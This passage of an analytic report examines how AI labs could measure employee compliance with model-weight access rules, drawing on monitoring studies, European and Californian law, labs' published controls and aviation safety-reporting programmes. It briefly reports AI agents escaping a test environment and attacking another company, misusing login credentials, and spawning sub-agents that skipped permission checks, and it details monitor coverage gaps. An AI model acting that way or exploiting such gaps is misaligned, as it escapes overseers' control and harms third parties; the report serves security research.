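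Later that month Meta paused the whole programme because of security concerns about the tool itself, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Meta stoppt internes Überwachungsprogramm* (Netzwoche, 2026) reported that the company was checking whether the programme had exposed sensitive employee data internally. Security monitoring carries the same risk. Screenshots from people who handle model weights would themselves be worth stealing, so a lab that stores them has another system to protect.

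This doesn't show that lab staff would revolt over transfer logs. Meta was collecting data to train AI rather than for security, shortly before it laid off about a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements. The 1,500 signatures were also equal to only about 2% of the roughly 79,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs. Signing meant revealing one's name to the employer, so the petition can't show how many others objected.

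The quieter resistance is more relevant to measurement. Mint reports that some employees delayed installing the tool and ignored the prompts to activate it. If staff at the invented lab did the same with a security tool, the gaps in its coverage wouldn't be random. Suppose 30 of the 300 staff put off the installation, including half of the 30 rule-breakers. The tool would then cover 270 people, of whom 15 break the rule. Even if it caught all 15, the lab would measure a prevalence of 5.6% instead of 10%. A pause button has the same flaw, since people would most want to use it during the half-hour in which they copy weights without approval.

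### The case for watching anyway

Security staff have good reasons to want monitoring despite these effects. Without a record of who copied what, a lab that suspects a theft has almost nothing to investigate. A log can also protect honest staff by showing that they had approval before making a copy, even if a manager remembers otherwise.

Monitoring does deter some misconduct. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge studies in which it reduced theft by restaurant workers. They think it works best when it targets a specific form of misconduct and brings an immediate response, as with shop workers who know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment with airline captains, who cut their fuel use most when they had a target to meet. The hospital studies also support deterrence, because staff clean their hands much more often during an audit.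 This makes the audit unreliable as a measurement, but it is the result the hospital wants.

That effect is hard to sustain once the auditor leaves, and recording alone doesn't seem to be enough. The São Paulo system ran around the clock, and compliance without an auditor was still only 40.3%. In the German unit, the dispensers recorded every use for months, and adherence returned to its old level as soon as each observation ended. But those dispensers didn't identify anyone, so staff risked nothing by walking past one. A transfer log records the account behind each copy. Staff who know that a colleague will ask about every unapproved transfer the next morning may behave more as they would in front of an auditor. This is a guess, but a lab could test it by following up every mismatch for some randomly chosen teams and a sample of mismatches for the rest.

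Monitoring deters thieves less than it deters researchers in a hurry, who will still be at work when someone reads the log. A thief may have left the country with the weights by then. Reviewing sensitive actions before they go ahead, as RAND recommends at its third security level, protects against theft better than reading a log afterwards.

Monitoring can discourage staff from reporting, and how much this matters depends partly on how complete the lab's logs are. If nearly every machine that can hold weights sends complete records to the central log, the lab loses fairly little when staff stop volunteering information. If half of those machines don't, the staff who use them are the lab's best source on what happens there, and a monitoring programme that makes them wary could deprive the lab of more information than it collects.

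The type of monitoring matters more than the amount, and most of the harm in the studies above comes from broad monitoring. A log of weight transfers covers a narrow activity for an obvious reason. Recording every keystroke would also capture private messages and draft complaints, but would add little to the count of unapproved copies, because a transfer log already records the account, time and destination.

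### Legal limits in Europe and California

Many leading AI labs have their main offices in California and other offices in the UK and the EU, so the same transfer log can fall under several sets of rules.

In the UK and the EU, the main constraint on staff monitoring is data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it treat a log entry tied to an employee's account as personal data. The employer must tell staff what it collects and why, and collect no more than the purpose requires. It also needs a legal ground. Consent rarely works because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so most employers rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against those of staff. Protecting model weights is a strong interest that should make a log of weight transfers easy to defend, though constant screenshots would be much harder to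 justify. Before any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must carry out a written impact assessment.

A lab that logs transfers to protect model weights can't simply reuse the log for other purposes, such as ranking researchers by output or training a model. Employees can ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds on them, which often includes their own log entries. These rules also cover survey answers that someone could match to a staff list, but not truly anonymous ones.

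European human rights law also supports telling staff about monitoring in advance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages, including private ones, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's judges had failed to protect his private life, partly because they hadn't established whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go. The UK remains bound by the court. The UK's data protection regulator accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime, so secretly watching a whole team to get an uninflated compliance rate would be very hard to justify. Reviewing logs that staff already know about raises fewer problems.

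In Germany, a works council like the one that distributed the car supplier's survey can also block a monitoring system. The law gives it a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts have applied this to any system capable of doing so, whatever the employer intends. An ordinary access log can therefore need the council's agreement. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. Dutch works councils also have to consent to monitoring systems, while French ones have a right to be consulted. A lab that wants to start logging transfers in all its offices on the same day should expect its European offices to take longer.

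California requires less of employers, and no works council has to agree. Since 2023 the state's consumer privacy act has covered employees of larger businesses. These businesses must tell staff what categories of data they collect and why, and must collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions that include some security uses. The state also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so recording an interview about workarounds requires the consent of everyone taking part.

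Legal protection for people who speak up is narrower than staff might assume. California law protects employees from retaliation when they report suspected breaches of the law, but copying weights without a second approval usually breaks only a company rule, so an employee who admits to it gains nothing from that law. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but only for staff who work on serious safety risks, and only for concerns about catastrophic danger or breaches of the law itself. The US National Labor Relations Act, which the Meta flyers cited, protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions. It could cover researchers who jointly complain that an approval rule is unworkable, but probably not one who quietly gets round it. Staff who report ordinary workarounds therefore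 depend on whatever written promise the lab gives them.

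## What is publicly known about weight-access checks at AI labs

No AI lab appears to have published how often its staff break a weight-access rule. Labs have published much more about which controls they have, but this doesn't show that staff follow them. A lab could truthfully report that its approval system refused every request without a second approver last quarter, even if someone copied weights that quarter by a route the system doesn't cover.

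Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, because it publishes more on this subject than its competitors. This makes its lapses easier to find, but it doesn't mean Anthropic has more of them.

### Anthropic's list of controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the approval system that came with ASL-3, the company's stricter set of protections. An employee who needs model weights must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorisation at that time. The permission expires automatically.

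Software enforces this rule, so the researcher whose approver was asleep would have been stuck. Less obvious workarounds are still possible. An approver can agree without reading the justification, and an employee can use a permission for a purpose other than the one she gave. Some tools or accounts may be exempt.

Anthropic comes closest to discussing workarounds in a list of future work, which includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Both therefore existed in May 2025, but Anthropic didn't publish how many or define "bypass", which could mean a formal exemption for an incompatible tool, an emergency override or a workaround. The line is still better evidence than most of Anthropic's report, since a company has little reason to invent such a problem.

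The same report puts 5.2% of employees in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% that Anthropic had expected to need. It also lists certifications, of which SOC 2 Type 2 is the most relevant because the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of time, usually by sampling. If an auditor samples 25 requests for weights from an approval system and finds a valid approval for each, a failure rate of up to about 11% is still plausible, by the same arithmetic as for the 200 clean sessions earlier. The sample would also miss any copy that never went through the approval system. Companies usually show these audit reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

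Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls on weights. Some limit workarounds whether or not staff cooperate. For example, cloud storage policies block anyone from writing weights to locations outside the company's perimeter, and bandwidth limits slow the transfer of multi-terabyte files. Others probably add friction, such as requiring staff to log in again every hour to use a privileged cloud identity. Anthropic withheld part of its description of the approval control, citing public safety. This is reasonable because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but the withheld text may include the details that matter most for judging compliance.

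Anthropic's ASL-3 protections also don't cover "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. All 300 cleared staff at the invented lab would fit this definition. Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights therefore doesn't cover the people whose compliance a lab would want to measure.

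Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed the specific controls required at each level. Anthropic has since dropped those lists as "overly rigid". Fixed lists go out of date, but outsiders now have fewer precise commitments to check the company against.

### Approving without reading

The February report also contains a rare published observation of how lab staff treat a check, in this case approval requests from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The agent usually asks for approval before running a command that the employee hasn't allowed in advance. Anthropic reports that the employees' review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop being careful. Most users let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

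This isn't necessarily a workaround, since staff may be allowed to do it. But people who approve requests for model weights are in a similar position, because nearly all those requests are legitimate too. If they become equally careless, a lab's records could show perfect compliance with the two-person rule while the second person adds very little protection.

Anthropic uses another AI model to check these agents for misaligned actions. In published results, this supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. In real use it flags around 10,000 cases a week. A second model removes common false alarms, a third tool summarises what is left, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the false-alarm filter. If the filter removed a fifth of the real cases, the combined detection rate would fall from 91% to 73%.

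For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor runs on at least a tenth of their agents' code edits and commands. A small minority opted out, some because they use the agent on customers' data, which the supervisor can't yet protect adequately. That is a good reason, but it leaves some work with sensitive data unsupervised.

### Who made the copy, the employee or her agent?

AI agents add a fifth explanation for the log entry in the first section, where one person copied a model to an outside server on her own approval. If an agent works through an employee's account, the server may record the same account, time and destination whether the employee or the agent ran the command. Anthropic found that, in very rare cases, its Opus 4.6 model used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended.

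Suppose a researcher at the invented lab has permission to use some weights until midnight. She asks an agent to get a debugging tool working and goes home. The tool runs only on an outside server, so the agent copies the weights there. The log shows a violation by her, but she would truthfully deny it in a survey.

If an employee clicked "approve" on an agent's command without reading it, she would be partly responsible, but it's hard to call that a deliberate departure from the rule. If she had told the agent to copy the weights however it could, that would be an ordinary workaround carried out by software. Separate accounts for agents would help a lab tell whether the employee or the agent ran the command, but the lab would also need the instructions she gave the agent to work out what she wanted.

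### Lapses that monitoring missed

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes several security lapses. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), goes through them for security specialists.

In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. This was more likely a mistake than a workaround, since the instructions were outdated. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing, and possibly nobody would have noticed.

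In another case, a filter against biological misuse was off for nearly a year on the platforms where outside contractors rate Anthropic's models. The setting that disabled the filter also disabled the logging of what it would have flagged, so the flag count would have been zero whether or not contractors misused the models. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models in that time. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

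According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It explained that the earlier assessment hadn't considered the contractor platforms. The lapse didn't involve weights, but it shows that a lab can be wrong in good faith about whether its safeguards are running.

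An outside tip revealed the third case. Contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for weeks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it, and reported that nobody had accessed weights.

Monitoring may catch few such events because it samples so little traffic. According to the August report, the main monitor covers 25% of the more consequential actions of common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 requests that an agent makes in the second category.

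### Plans for fuller records

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, includes a plan to have central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 1, 2027. AI would analyse the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". If this works, Anthropic would have much of the telemetry it needs to count workarounds. But software designed to detect theft or sabotage won't necessarily flag a researcher who bypasses a check to save time, and staff who expect it to monitor everything they write may ask fewer questions.

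The roadmap also describes work on isolated environments, which are computer systems cut off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

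Anthropic doesn't give a figure for that slowdown in the roadmap. The tests are still useful, because a lab that knows which tasks a control slows down can fix the delays before staff look for a workaround. However, a test workload only measures how much longer a job takes, not what a researcher with a deadline would do about the delay.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's recent publications are mostly about controlling models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most capable models without live internet access and monitoring all internal uses in which they operate tools. OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to escape, which is a form of planted test.

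Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results from OpenAI's new monitoring. In the first, OpenAI replayed the activity from July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems. This is a good result, but OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to that incident, so a miss would have been worrying. In September a model reached the internet in a way OpenAI hadn't planned for, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. That is better evidence, though such an account might not include escapes that the system missed.

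On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. Such a test can find a security gap that an employee has left open for convenience, but it won't show how many employees do this.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability it tracks. These levels are targets for protecting weights, and a lab could adopt the right one without knowing whether its staff followed the rules that came with it.

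### What insiders told Reuters

In November 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation of security at OpenAI. Three people familiar with its practices said that the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools to suit their work, and the changes weren't always tested for security. OpenAI replied that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

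These accounts are some of the best public evidence of what lab staff do, as opposed to what they are told to do. They don't establish that staff worked around a rule, because the article doesn't mention one that required testing. If there was no such rule, the fault lay with the company. "Often" could also mean every week or a few times a year. OpenAI's reply is about the present, so it and these accounts could both be true.

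The sources said little about weights. Five people complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared store. OpenAI said that this store doesn't contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls. The earlier press report of tighter compartments at OpenAI described the opposite problem: staff couldn't see enough. Both accounts could be accurate for different teams or different years.

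Some staff had raised security concerns with managers and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some came away thinking that leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". People who leave may be more critical than those who stay, so six people can't represent a whole company. But their complaints suggest that OpenAI could have learned about some of these problems by following up on staff concerns.

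OpenAI's spokesperson said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working. Reuters also reported, citing one source, that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

### A theft already in the logs

Court cases can be more informative than company documents because prosecutors have to set out what happened and when. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. The files were about chips and data-centre software, not model weights.

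According to the indictment, he copied files for about a year from May 2022. Google discovered the copies at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after he began. It had just learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and it then searched the history of his network activity. Google had already collected telemetry of the uploads but hadn't recognised them as theft.

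Earlier that month Google had noticed a more recent upload and asked him about it. He said he had wanted evidence of his own work. An honest employee with a workaround might say much the same, so asking people about a flagged transfer can't reliably rule out theft. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google office while he was in China, which would have made the door records falsely show him at the office.

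The case is weak evidence of how common such copying is, because only thefts that a company has discovered and prosecutors have chosen to pursue reach court, and workarounds almost never do. The case does show how long one instance of copying went unnoticed at a company with far more security experience than most AI start-ups.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he had looked up executives' travel with an AI tool meant for employees. If so, he needed no workaround, because his job gave him access to the tool.

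### RAND's levels, two years on

Since RAND published its recommendations in 2024, labs have adopted its vocabulary and some of its measures. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy names RAND's fourth security level and recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive.

Anthropic doesn't meet that standard itself. It says in its August report that its current protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new methods, and it claims that no other leading developer can stop them either. Labs have therefore accepted that people with access are a risk, but their strongest public commitments still mostly concern outsiders.

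### Did Anthropic keep its promise?

The most detailed public argument about compliance concerns whether a company follows its own policy. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), pointed out that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. Its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that staff at any of these companies could probably extract the weights if a senior executive ordered it, and he doubted that Anthropic could verify the companies' records of who had touched the machines. On his argument, Anthropic would be breaking its promise even if nobody ever tried to steal the weights.

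Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions for the companies named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered instead that the threat was outside the policy's scope, because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders, which he understood to include people at a partner company who had authorised access. He also doubted that the cloud companies would attempt such a theft, and thought it would add little to the danger the policy was meant to address, which is mainly terrorism by individuals or small groups.

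Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that under the broader reading, the excluded group might contain 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky replied that the group would include fewer people from outside the company than from inside it, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights. Habryka answered that the policy refers to people with access to the *systems* that process weights, which is a larger group. He thought an actual attempt was unlikely, with about a 6% chance over the following year for the three companies combined.

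Habryka had the better case on the wording, since the policy lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers and then uses "insider" without extending the term to anyone else. Karnofsky had a reasonable argument about which threats deserve attention, and he said he would push for clearer language. But Anthropic's February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders as "insiders who" have certain kinds of access, which left it unclear whether a partner's staff count.

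Neither side produced any evidence about what people had done. They disagreed about the rule, so even a perfect log couldn't have settled the question. The dispute also exposes a gap in any count of copies based on a lab's own telemetry. If another company runs the building and the machines, some of the records belong to that company, and the lab may have to rely on them without being able to check them.

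### What outside evaluators may see

Outside reviewers have already had access to some confidential material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its view that this risk was very low. A METR employee also spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. These reviews concern what AI models might do, but they show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

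METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

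Anthropic is setting up three levels of access.

| Level | Evaluator | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, which works on biological risks | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | None named yet | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details |
| Third | METR | Roughly what an employee in risk assessment sees | Much the same as the second level |

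Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

An evaluator allowed to publish findings on a lab's practices could report how many exceptions to the weight-access rule are open, or what share of requests an approver accepts within seconds. The announced terms do not commit METR to examining this. METR's expertise is in evaluating models, and its access, described as "roughly the access of risk assessment staff", may not include the logs of who copied weights.

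METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement should help METR learn about the company, but it isn't a written promise of confidentiality, which interviews about workarounds need.

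Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Bank inspectors have legal powers, while METR is there by agreement with the company it evaluates. The lab also chooses its evaluators, and outside experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence.

Anthropic also has some discretion over reviews of its risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

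### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, so a lab that claimed full compliance while knowing of routine violations would take a legal risk. The law doesn't require labs to measure how often violations happen or to publish a rate, so a lab that never measured them would have little information to misstate.

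Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. An unapproved copy that a researcher deletes the next morning would not appear in the state's records. The anonymous internal channel described earlier must also give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. Monthly updates would also be worth giving to people who report ordinary workarounds, few of which would qualify for the legal channel.

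The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to say which attackers their defences are meant to stop, which must include insiders. It also calls for strict limits on who can access unreleased weights, background checks on people who might get such access, and training in recognising and reporting insider threats.

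The code's signs of a healthy attitude to risk also include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and are familiar with the company's safety framework. Another sign is that staff use the internal channels and the company acts on what they report. A lab that runs such a survey could add a question about copying weights, but the surveys the code describes cover only how staff feel about speaking up and what they understand. An employee could truthfully give reassuring answers to every question the day after copying weights without approval.

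## How an AI lab could measure compliance with one weight-access rule

Airlines have spent decades trying to learn how their crews deviate from the rules without making them afraid to speak up. No AI lab has published a comparable scheme for model weights, so a lab that wants to measure compliance can start with the airlines' methods.

### How airlines separate learning from discipline

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), a voluntary US programme, is the airline counterpart of a transfer log. Recorders on the aircraft store measurements such as speed and height, and software picks out flights that crossed a limit set by the airline, for instance by descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, explains how to run such a programme. The software hides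 anything that could identify the crew when it first processes the data. According to AOPA, an organisation of US aircraft owners and pilots, only one person, the gatekeeper, can see the identifying details. The gatekeeper can recover the names for a limited time and is usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' association. Nobody may question a crew about a flight unless the gatekeeper agrees.

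In the FAA's model plan, the airline promises never to discipline a pilot on the basis of FOQA data. The FAA receives only combined figures without names. If an airline sees a dangerous trend and does too little about it, the FAA can withdraw its approval and the legal protection that comes with it.

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects what pilots, mechanics and other staff report about safety problems, including their own violations. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires a committee to review each report, with one member from the airline's management, one from the employee group and one FAA inspector. The members must agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it, but if they can't agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides. Once they accept a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who sent it. The committee may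 ask that person to retrain, and the retraining stays out of their personnel file.

The airline can't use the report for discipline either, but it can act on evidence it obtained another way. Pilots can also report to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2024) bars the FAA from using those reports for enforcement.

ASAP handles excluded reports in two ways. If a report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence and pass it to the police. If the committee rejects a report for another reason, such as recklessness, the inspector passes on only the basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation. The FAA then has to build any case from its own investigation.

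A lab can't copy these exclusions, because every workaround is deliberate. ASAP also rejects any act by someone who knew it was prohibited, apart from some in-flight emergencies, and the FOQA rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), withholds protection from deliberate acts. An earlier version of the ASAP guidance gave the example of a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant on an engine valve to avoid delaying a job. He is in much the same position as the researcher who copied weights while her approver was asleep.

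Deliberate departures from the rules aren't rare in aviation. Besides the two programmes above, airlines use the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights. The FAA describes FOQA as showing the aircraft's perspective and ASAP as showing the pilot's, while LOSA also captures flights that go well. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, analysed 700 LOSA observations at the US Air Force's transport command. Observers recorded at least one deliberate departure on 40% of the flights, and the true figure may be higher because crews can see the observer. Cord and Powell suggest treating these departures as a sign of a flawed process.

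Crews that deliberately departed from procedure also made more unintentional errors. Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentionally Noncompliant* reports on an archive of more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Flights with no deliberate departure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights where observers saw one. This is a reason to want data on deliberate departures, which ASAP excludes. It doesn't show that breaking a rule causes errors, since a tired or careless crew may do both.

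### Have the aviation programmes worked?

There is better evidence of what goes wrong with these programmes than of how many accidents they prevent. The FAA wrote in 2004 that airlines with FOQA-type programmes agreed that the programmes had prevented serious incidents, and that British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had run theirs for over 20 years. It also conceded that valuing accidents that never happened is almost impossible. The FAA was still renewing its paperwork for FOQA in 2026, so airlines and pilots evidently tolerate the arrangement.

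The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reviewed ASAP more critically in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). An inspector had prompted the audit by complaining after an ASAP committee accepted a report on a 2006 accident in El Paso, in which a mechanic died while two pilots ran up an engine. The auditors found that the FAA's representative on the committee had previously flown for the same airline as the two pilots and had passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline.

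Pilots lost trust too. Those at Delta, American Airlines, US Airways and Comair left the programme after disputes over what could happen to someone who reported. At Delta, the union objected to extra flying tests for pilots who had sent in reports, and the pilots stayed out for about two years. At American, the airline and the union couldn't agree on when the airline could discipline a pilot over an event it had also discovered independently.

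The auditors' most useful finding for a lab is that reported problems weren't always fixed. One airline received 310 reports in a single quarter, and the FAA's summary for that quarter listed three safety improvements and included nothing about the other reports. At another airline, missed checklist items were among the most serious problems in early 2006 and were still a problem two quarters later. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) describes a later audit, which found that the FAA also wasn't making effective use of data from a similar programme for air traffic controllers. Protecting people who report seems to be enough to get reports, but someone still has to fix the problems they describe.

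Confidentiality rules kept the auditors out of the airlines' data, so they couldn't check whether committees had accepted other accidents. A lab that promises secrecy to its staff should therefore decide in advance which outsider can inspect the programme.

### Where a lab differs from an airline

At a large airline, a record without its date and flight number could belong to any of a great many pilots. The hypothetical lab has only 300 cleared staff, so the name of the model and the hour of the copy might identify the person who made it. Most labs also have no union to choose a gatekeeper and no regulator to sit on a committee.

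Pilots also want to land safely, whereas a thief gains from the theft the lab wants to prevent. The thief may work for a hostile state that can bribe or threaten people, including a gatekeeper. An airline can wait a month to review an unusual landing, but if a lab waits a month to look at an unapproved copy, someone may already have sold it.

The lab therefore needs to separate securing the copy from identifying the person. As soon as someone finds an unapproved copy, the security team locks the machine it went to and checks whether the file has gone anywhere else, which it can do without knowing whose account made the copy. A gatekeeper speaks to the account holder only after that, since asking earlier would warn a thief. If the file has gone elsewhere, or the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, the gatekeeper must hand over the name. In an emergency, two senior people together can unlock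 a name without the gatekeeper. The lab should report the number of these unlocks to staff each quarter, because emergency access can easily become routine, as it has in hospitals.

The lab should promise not to discipline anyone for an unapproved copy if they made it for work, reported it before anyone asked and helped to secure it. The promise would not cover anyone who copied weights for personal gain, gave them to an outsider or lied about what happened. Someone who kept breaking the rule after the lab had provided a workable way to comply would also lose protection, as repeat offenders can under ASAP.

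This means the promise covers some uncomfortable cases. A researcher who logs in as the absent approver has falsified a record, which ASAP would exclude. A lab should probably still protect her if she reports it, because the log will show a valid approval and the lab might never find out any other way.

The promise should also cover copies that appear in the logs, an issue American and its pilots fell out over. Otherwise, people who suspect that their copy was logged won't report it. In the earlier capture–recapture example, if half of the people who made the eight matched copies stopped reporting, the estimate would rise from 60 violations to 90.

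### One quarter at the invented lab

The table shows one quarter of compliance measurements for the rule that a second person must approve any copy of the weights leaving the research environment. The outside body could be a university group or a nonprofit that has signed a confidentiality agreement with the lab and made a written promise to staff.

| Step | Who does it | What they see | What they may not pass on |
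|---|---|---|---|
| Define a violation | Security staff, researchers and the outside body | The rule and existing exceptions | Exceptions that would help a thief |
| Compare approvals with copies | An internal auditor who can't open the raw logs | Both lists, with codes in place of names | Single entries, except to a gatekeeper or the outside body |
| Ask about unmatched copies | Two gatekeepers elected by cleared staff | The names behind the codes | Names, unless the promise doesn't cover the case |
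| Plant test copies | Testers who didn't write the alert | The list of test copies | The list, until the quarter ends |
| Collect reports and run the survey | The outside body | Reports and survey answers | Anything that could identify a person |
| Interview staff | Interviewers from the outside body | What people say | Who took part and who said what |
| Combine the results | A statistician at the outside body | Copies without names, and reports | Which copies matched a report |

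The lab could count a session as a violation if someone copies a tenth or more of a model's weights to a machine outside the research environment before a second authorised person has approved the copy. Pieces copied in the same week count together, to stop people from avoiding the rule by splitting a file. A copy covered by a written exception is not a violation. A copy approved late is still a violation, but the auditor marks it separately. The auditor also separately marks copies made by an AI agent through an employee's account.

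The lab should then keep the definition fixed. The FAA warns that changing what counts as an event can spoil comparisons over time. If the lab has to change the definition, the auditor can count one quarter's events under both the old and new definitions.

Software replaces each account name in the approvals register and the transfer log with a random code, using the same code in both. The auditor can then match the two lists without learning who anyone is. Each of the two gatekeepers holds half of the key to the codes, so a hostile state would have to corrupt both to identify the account holders. A gatekeeper who speaks to an account holder tells the auditor only whether the copy was a workaround, a mistake or an approved exception.

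The testers make 40 copies of a harmless file at random times, with the knowledge of one senior manager. Any that are logged will also appear in the auditor's list of transfers without approval, so the lab must remove them before publishing a count. The number of test copies on that list shows how many reached the transfer log, which tests the logging separately from the alert.

Reports come in throughout the quarter, and the survey goes out the week after it ends. With so few staff, a direct question on an anonymous form will usually give a better estimate than randomized response with a spinner. To catch careless answers, the survey also asks whether respondents copied weights to a server that never existed.

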